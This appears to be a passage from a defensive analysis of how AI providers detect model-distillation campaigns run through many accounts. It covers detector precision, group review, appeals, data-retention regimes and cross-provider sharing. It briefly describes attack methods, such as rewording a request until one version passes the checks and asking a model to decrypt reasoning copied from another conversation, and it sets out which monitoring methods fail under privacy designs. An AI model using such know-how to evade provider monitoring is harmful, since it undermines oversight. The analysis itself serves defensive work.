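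In one case, fraudsters spent money from stolen credit cards at colluding merchants. Only 17% of the users the detector flagged were on the police list. When staff examined flagged users who were not on the list, the estimated precision rose to at least 87%. Counting unlisted users as innocent would therefore have badly underestimated the detector's precision. Outside confirmation is even rarer for distillation, because the operator has no need to publish anything.

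### Looking for what it missed

Inspecting flagged accounts can't measure recall. In the example, 500 campaign accounts are among the roughly 4.95 million unflagged accounts, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged accounts would contain about one of them. To find 100, staff would have to inspect about a million accounts. They could concentrate on accounts just below the threshold, but would then miss any campaign whose accounts score no higher than ordinary ones.

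At Grab, He and Loh could compare the detector's results with lists of known fraudsters. In the stolen-card case, only 56% of the known fraudsters showed the warning sign, so recall could be no higher than that. In the discount-code abuse case, recall was above 99%. But the lists included only fraudsters who had already been caught, so both calculations leave out those who escaped all of Grab's checks.

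A provider with two detectors can estimate the total number of campaign accounts from the overlap in what they find. Suppose a detector based on payment cards finds 3,000 campaign accounts and one based on prompts finds 2,000, with 1,500 in common. The second detector found half of the accounts that the first found. If the two detect accounts independently, the second also found about half of all campaign accounts, so the estimated total is 4,000.

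An operator who is careless about cards is probably careless about prompts too, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) estimates undetected fraud among firms with a more elaborate model, but it also has to assume something, namely that some firms are almost certain to commit fraud. The paper acknowledges that nobody can verify this from audit records, which show only the fraud that auditors caught. A low figure could mean that there is little fraud or that auditors miss most of it.

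### Judging groups instead of accounts

Now suppose the 5,000 campaign accounts form 50 campaigns of 100. The account graph also contains 2,000 innocent groups of 100, such as offices and classes, and all other customers are unconnected. A detector that classifies groups, again with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, flags 45 campaigns and 20 innocent groups. Precision rises from 8% to 69%, and wrongly flagged accounts fall from 49,950 to 2,000. Most of this improvement comes from not flagging unconnected customers.

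The 1% may be hard to achieve, though, because the remaining innocent groups are the customers who look most like campaigns. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of them, that is 20,000 innocent accounts, and precision drops to 18%.

Each error also affects more accounts. If the detector flags the 45 campaigns and a single university with 20,000 accounts, 98% of the flagged groups are guilty but 82% of the flagged accounts are innocent. Publishing only the first figure would be very misleading. A missed campaign means 100 missed accounts. With only 50 campaigns in the test, catching 45 is compatible with a true recall anywhere between about 78% and 97%.

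A group can also contain both coordinated and innocent accounts. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) scores a group of n accounts as n × p², where p is the share that is coordinated. The score is the average number of coordinated accounts an analyst would catch by inspecting one random member and flagging the whole group if that member is coordinated. A group of 100 accounts, 80 of them coordinated, scores 64. By the same reasoning, the analyst would wrongly accuse an average of 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 innocent accounts.

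Groups with looser boundaries include more of a ring's members but also more bystanders. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) looks for reviewers who secretly help each other. Its broadest grouping included about 80% of the ring, but about 45% of the people in that grouping were innocent.

Grouping accounts makes review much faster. On one day of the discount fraud at Grab, staff could have examined 59 drivers instead of the 3,196 customers connected to them.

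### Who looks like a campaign?

| Innocent group | What its accounts may share | What could clear it |
|---|---|---|
| University | addresses, term dates, prompts about the same assignment | verified university email addresses |
| Company behind one gateway | addresses, payment card, client software | confirmation from the company |
| Customers of one mobile carrier | a small pool of public addresses | separate devices and payment methods |
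| Team that evaluates models | subject, request settings, repeated prompts | a named team and a known set of test questions |
| Lawful aggregator | cards, addresses, many people's prompts | a contract with the provider |

Carriers are probably the easiest to clear, because their customers share little except IP addresses. A university is harder to clear if 200 students send the same exercise the evening before a deadline. It may be impossible to tell an evaluation team from a distiller by prompts alone. A lawful aggregator is the hardest to clear, because its traffic can be the same as a banned reseller's, and the only difference is that the aggregator has the provider's permission.

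Innocent individuals can look suspicious too. Examples from He and Loh include family members who share a device and enthusiasts who modify their phones. In Lee's simulation, an active distillation account has about four sessions a day with 33 requests each, while an innocent heavy user has about five sessions with 25. The distillation account is more regular in its timing and wording, but a researcher who runs a script might be just as regular.

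### Bans and appeals

The available figures on bans cover all kinds of misuse. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese technology news article from 新智元, reports figures that Anthropic published in July. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts and received 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded.

An appeal can fail because the ban was right or because the review was poor, so the low success rate doesn't establish the article's claim that Anthropic would rather ban innocent people than miss a guilty one. Successful appeals amount to 0.37% of all bans, which would be the error rate if every other ban was correct. If the bans nobody appealed were wrong as often as appealed bans were overturned, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. The true figure could lie between these two estimates, since an innocent customer has more reason to appeal but may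 give up or open another account.

A provider would learn more from appeals if it recorded which detector led to each ban. It could then compare how often reviewers overturn each detector's bans. It could also review a random sample of bans that nobody appealed, which would help fill the largest gap in the published figures.

Identity checks can also lead to disputed bans. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people who say Anthropic blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. One of them is a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason, so it isn't clear whether these bans were mistakes or followed its rules.

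### What should happen to a flagged account?

At 8% precision, banning every flagged account would punish about 11 innocent customers for each guilty one. A provider could ask for verification first. Suppose 95% of innocent customers pass and 80% of campaign accounts fail or don't respond. Of the 54,450 flagged accounts in the example, about 2,500 innocent ones and 3,600 guilty ones would then lose access. Precision would rise to 59%, which is still poor. The innocent customers who fail would probably include companies whose software runs unattended.

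A temporary usage limit does less harm and is easy to reverse. In Lee's simulation, limits and extra monitoring expire, so a wrongly suspected customer recovers. But the Alibaba case suggests that a limit low enough to slow a campaign that spreads its requests widely would also stop many ordinary developers. The more skilled operators in Lee's simulation also shift work from suspended accounts to the remaining ones, which become up to three times as active.

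A limit on a whole group's combined usage would be harder to evade this way, though it would hurt a wrongly flagged university more. Unlike a ban, it would let the provider watch how the accounts respond. If 100 supposedly unrelated accounts all move their work to the same new accounts, that is further evidence that one operator controls them. The group may well be innocent if the owners write in separately to complain.

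Human review suits groups better than single accounts. Reviewing the 54,450 flagged accounts would take about 9,000 hours at ten minutes each, while reviewing the 65 flagged groups would take 195 hours even at three hours each. Reviewers could ask a university or company to confirm its accounts before anyone loses access, and could ban only the guilty accounts in a mixed group. If an operator is using a stolen key, reviewers could cancel the key and warn its owner instead of banning the account.

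## What can be detected when the provider cannot read the prompts?

A reviewer deciding whether a group of accounts belongs to a university or a distiller will want to read some of its prompts. For some customers this is impossible, because the provider deletes prompts immediately or stores them where its staff can't open them. *Content visibility*, the provider's ability to read prompts and responses, therefore varies by customer.

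### How long does the text exist?

Ordinarily, Anthropic deletes API prompts and responses within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, and OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic can keep text that its automated systems have flagged for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*.

A month of logs is enough to cover a short campaign. When OpenAI stopped the July extraction campaign after four weeks, the earliest prompts would still have been in its logs. But by the last day of the 45-day Alibaba campaign, any unflagged prompts from the first two weeks could already have been deleted.

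Under *zero data retention* (ZDR), the provider doesn't store the text after sending the response. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this only to customers they approve. Software still checks each request as it passes through, and Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may also keep flagged text. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks for these customers assess each interaction separately. Under ZDR, the provider therefore mainly loses the ability to compare requests.

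That loss led Anthropic to restrict ZDR for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, it has required most ZDR customers who want to use Claude Fable 5 and similar models to accept 30-day retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same request, perhaps hundreds of times, until one version gets through. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each access.

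Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's requirement with OpenAI's choice to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR). However, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models. It may then store their text in encrypted form, which only software can examine unless the law requires human review. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead let staff read the text that its classifiers flag.

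### Logs that the customer keeps

Both companies have since developed a compromise in which the customer stores the prompts and responses. OpenAI previewed its version, *Private Safety Processing*, in August 2026. OpenAI's software looks for patterns across related interactions. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert but doesn't see the text unless the customer chooses to share it, for example to appeal.

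Anthropic announced a similar system, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the software analyses a rolling window of traffic in the customer's own cloud storage and sends any flags directly to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to find staff to handle the alerts.

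Sending the alert to the customer makes sense when the customer is a bank with a dishonest employee or a stolen key. If the customer is behind the misuse, the alert warns them to change tactics. OpenAI's signal at least lets OpenAI decide whether to act.

Neither announcement explains whether the software compares one customer's logs with another's. Anthropic says detection requires data correlated "across time and accounts", but those accounts could all belong to one bank. To find a campaign spread over 25,000 unrelated customers, the software would have to compare logs across their separate stores.

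This gap may matter less than it seems, because an operator with thousands of fraudulent accounts is unlikely to get ZDR approved for them. Consumer subscriptions, which some distillers buy in bulk, don't qualify. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ZDR has never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Stolen keys are more worrying, because an operator who steals a key from a ZDR customer also gets that customer's privacy arrangement.

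### Cloud platforms and sealed hardware

A customer can also reach a model through a cloud company. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud, the cloud company is the *data processor*, meaning it handles the customer's data under its own retention terms. Even when a model requires 30-day retention, the text stays in Amazon's or Google's environment. Anthropic remains the data processor on some other cloud services, including Microsoft Foundry.

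The cloud company may also hold the payment and sign-up records. It then has the best material for an account graph, while another company knows most about how people misuse the model. The terms can also confuse customers. In *Zero Data Retention on Azure Open AI DataZone LLM Deployments*, a question on Microsoft's support site, Choueiter (2025) reports that Azure had approved a request to remove logging but hadn't made clear whether this meant full or partial zero data retention.

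In *confidential computing*, a processor runs the model in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner can't read, and *remote attestation* lets the customer check which software is running there. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple, Google and Meta already run such systems, but users still have to trust the hardware maker and the abuse monitoring, among other things.

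Safety checks can run inside the protected area if the provider builds them in. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that this can support strong safeguards without routine human access, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. Appeals are difficult because someone has to judge whether an alarm was false.

Some designs hide the customer as well as the prompt. An announcement on the Cloud Security Alliance's website introduces OpenPCC, a standard for private AI computing. Its anonymisation scheme is meant to protect customers from analysis of timing, payments and metadata, the records that an account graph needs.

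| Arrangement | Where is the text kept? | Who can read it? | What can automated checks compare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retention | with the provider, for up to 30 days unless flagged | the provider's authorised staff | many requests |
| ZDR | nowhere, with exceptions such as flagged text | normally nobody | nothing, as they judge each request alone |
| Customer-held logs | in the customer's storage | the customer | related requests |
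| Bedrock and Google-managed Claude | with the cloud company, if at all | depends on the cloud company's terms | depends on the platform |
| Confidential computing | depends on the design | nobody at the host, if the protection works | whatever the protected software allows |

### How WhatsApp finds bulk senders

Messaging services have dealt with unreadable text for longer than AI providers have. WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption by default in 2016, so only the sender and recipient can read a message. Its white paper *Stopping Abuse* (February 2019) describes how the company still finds accounts that send messages in bulk. In the previous three months, WhatsApp banned more than two million accounts a month, out of 1.5 billion monthly users. More than 75% of the banned accounts had no recent user reports against them.

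About 20% of the WhatsApp bans came at registration. WhatsApp checks whether somebody has recently abused a similar phone number and whether the computer network has a suspicious history. After registration, it measures how fast an account acts. It automatically bans an account that registered five minutes ago and tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds.

A new account that writes to dozens of people who don't have it in their contacts could belong to a spammer or to someone with a new phone number, so WhatsApp considers how suspicious the registration was. It also looks for messages that arrive without the "typing" indicator, which spammers' software may not be able to fake.

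WhatsApp now bans tens of millions of accounts a month, according to Meta's *Scam Protection Center*. The increase could reflect better detection, more abuse, or banned users who keep opening new accounts.

WhatsApp's experience is good evidence that a company can find bulk abuse on a huge scale without reading messages. But WhatsApp trains its detectors on accounts it has already banned and uses user reports to help improve them, so its approach isn't label-free. The white paper calls mistaken bans rare without giving a rate, and it doesn't estimate how many abusive accounts go undetected.

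Several of its signals also depend on most people typing slowly. Nearly all API customers use programs to send requests, so a new account that sends 100 requests in 15 seconds may belong to a developer running a first test.

The biggest difference between WhatsApp and an AI API is that a WhatsApp message has a recipient. Without reading the text, WhatsApp can see which account wrote to which, and whether the recipient already had the sender's number. These links resemble the friend requests that Sybil detectors use. The recipient can also block the sender or report the message, which gives WhatsApp evidence from someone the sender doesn't control. An API request goes only to the provider, so there is no other recipient to report it. If a scammer uses a model to write messages and sends them through WhatsApp, only WhatsApp can see which accounts received them.

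### Which kinds of abuse need content?

*Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) surveyed how online services detect abuse. Thirteen people from 11 companies and organisations responded between April and June 2021, representing services from WhatsApp to a website with about 2,000 monthly users. Nine said their services used metadata, nine said their services scanned content automatically, and all 13 said their services used reports from users or outsiders.

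The table shows how many of the nine who used metadata applied it to each kind of abuse. The last column shows which method the nine who scanned content found most useful. Most of this second group also used metadata.

| Type of abuse | Services that use metadata to detect it | Most useful method, according to content scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Bots and inauthentic behaviour | 9 | metadata |
| Spam | 9 | metadata and content scanning, tied |
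| Phishing and malware | 8 | content scanning |
| Child sexual abuse imagery | 8 | content scanning |
| Grooming and other child exploitation | 6 | content scanning |
| Harassment | 5 | user reports |
| Misinformation | 5 | user reports |
| Terrorism | 5 | user reports |
| Hate speech | 2 | user reports |
| Self-harm | 1 | user reports |

Child sexual abuse imagery was the only type of abuse for which the services in Pfefferkorn's survey strongly agreed about content scanning. Across all 13 respondents, user reports ranked first for nine of the 12 types of abuse, including bots, and metadata never ranked first alone.

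Mass distillation resembles spam and bots more than hate speech because it depends on many accounts and many requests, which is mildly encouraging for a provider that has only metadata. A request for help with a weapon is more like the categories at the bottom of the table, where one message can do the harm and its meaning matters most. The AI provider also lacks user reports, the method these services valued most.

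Thirteen answers are too few to establish much. Pfefferkorn warns that the services reported on themselves, that the sample leans towards large US companies, and that the survey didn't define "most useful". A service might have meant that a method found more abuse, made fewer mistakes or cost less.

### Which methods still work?

| Method | ZDR | Prompts and customers both hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cards, addresses and devices | works | fails |
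| Synchronised activity and dispatcher tests | works | fails |
| Patterns of request size and timing, as in HyperVision | works | fails |
| Matching near-copies of prompts | works if the provider keeps hashes | can't link the copies to accounts |
| Comparing topics across accounts | works if the provider keeps embeddings | can't link the topics to accounts |
| Reading a suspicious group's prompts | fails | fails |

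If a provider can't tell whether two requests came from the same customer, it has no account graph. A campaign then looks much like the unlinkable identities that Sun and colleagues studied, even if its operator takes no precautions. If confidential computing hides only the text, the provider can still build the graph.

Output templates are a partial exception to the loss of content under ZDR. OpenAI classes them as system data, and Anthropic stores them for up to 24 hours after their last use so that the feature works. Neither company says it uses rare templates to link accounts.

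Most methods that compare prompts don't need the original text for long. MinHash needs about 100 numbers per prompt, Khilar's detector needs embeddings, and Clio works mainly from summaries. A provider could calculate these while it handles the request and then delete the text.

MinHash numbers and embeddings can reveal what a customer wrote. Suppose a hospital sends a standard letter in which only the diagnosis is unknown, and there are 10,000 possible diagnoses. Anyone who has the letter's MinHash numbers and knows the hash functions can try all 10,000 versions and see which one matches. Embeddings can also reveal a good deal about the text they were computed from. A customer who paid for deletion might reasonably object to the provider keeping either.

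Classifier results reveal less, and Anthropic already keeps them. They can also be useful when combined with an account graph. Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of ordinary requests and 0.5% of a campaign's. An account with 33 requests would usually have no flags in either case. A linked group of 1,000 such accounts would have about 33 flags if it were innocent and about 165 if it were a campaign. If errors are independent, the innocent group's count would seldom differ from 33 by more than 12. In practice, a harmless product whose prompts trigger false flags would trigger them for all its customers, so a high count would be a reason to contact the group's owners before banning anyone.

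The provider also has to choose the features before it knows what it is looking for. If it later discovers a new extraction trick, it can search for earlier uses or run a new classifier only on text it has kept.

### Is the lost detection worth the privacy?

Stored prompts can reach people the customer never expected to read them. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a court made OpenAI produce 20 million user chats. Customers have also told Anthropic that rules restrict who may see legally privileged material, non-public information and drug-safety reports. A bank or hospital might have to avoid a model if the provider's staff could read the prompts they send.

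How much detection a provider loses depends on which customers' prompts it cannot read. Grouping related conversations improved Brown and colleagues' monitor for distributed hacking only moderately. Pooling accounts raised detection of Khilar's narrow-subject distillation campaigns from almost none to most. A provider that deleted every customer's prompts immediately would lose much of that improvement unless it kept embeddings or something similar.

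Deleting the prompts of a few thousand vetted companies harms detection much less, because the typical fraudulent account isn't among them. Approval should therefore depend on checks that a reseller or a front company would struggle to pass. For the most capable models, logs kept by the customer seem better than pure zero data retention, provided that the AI company receives enough information to act against a dishonest customer. The logs would also help an honest customer discover that its key had been stolen.

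Designs that hide customers' identities are harder to reconcile with detection. They protect journalists and dissidents from the provider itself, but they also protect distillers. A provider could limit the damage by offering anonymity only for less capable models, or by enforcing a purchase limit on each customer before the system anonymises them.

### One campaign, several providers

Even a provider that reads every prompt sees only the part of a campaign that runs through its own service. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese AI companies deliberately spread their operations across providers. The agencies recommend correlating activity across model providers, cloud platforms and *aggregators*, which sell access to many models.

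A campaign becomes harder for each provider to detect as the operator splits its accounts among more providers. In the earlier example with a threshold of five shared addresses, each of the campaign's 1,000 accounts had edges to about 34 others. If the operator split the accounts evenly among four providers, each account would still have edges to eight or nine others at the same provider, which is enough to find the group. If the operator split them among 20 providers and platforms, the average would fall below two, and the accounts at each one would start to separate into disconnected groups.

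Companies already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded in 2023. Its *Progress Update* says that members may share details of potential threat actors, attack vectors and cyber-threat indicators, which are technical traces such as an attacker's network address. The exchange is limited to member firms, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, so a cloud company or aggregator outside the group wouldn't benefit. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the three companies use the forum to help detect distillation.

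Techniques are the easiest thing to share, because a description of one needn't contain any customer's data. In the July campaign, the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to decrypt it in another. CyberScoop reports OpenAI as saying that other companies' models had the same weakness and that it shared information about the incident with groups including the forum.

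Addresses and cards from a confirmed campaign are more sensitive but still manageable. Another provider can spread suspicion from them to linked accounts, as it would from its own bans. But they are labels, so they help only after somebody has found part of the campaign. To find a campaign spread too thinly for any single provider to notice, companies would have to join their graphs, which means comparing records of innocent customers.

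Competition law is one obstacle to joining account graphs across providers. A joined graph would show rivals which businesses buy from whom and how much they use. AI companies aren't sure what antitrust guidance allows them to share, according to *AI rivals unite against Chinese model theft*, The Slop News' summary of the Bloomberg report.

Privacy law also limits what a provider can share. EU law often treats network addresses as personal data, so a provider needs a legal basis for passing them on. Fraud prevention can be that basis, but this is easier to argue for 40 accounts tied to a confirmed campaign than for every customer.

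Hashing the addresses first doesn't solve this, because there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and a computer can hash them all and look for matches. *Private set intersection* is safer because it lets two companies find the addresses they have in common without revealing the rest. But the shared addresses would include popular VPN exits and company gateways, so the companies would also have to agree in advance on how rare an address must be to count.

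Sharing can also spread mistakes. If a provider shared every account flagged by the detector in the earlier example, which had 8% precision, 92% of those accounts would be innocent. A customer wrongly banned by one company could then lose access to several, and might have to appeal to each without learning which company first accused them.
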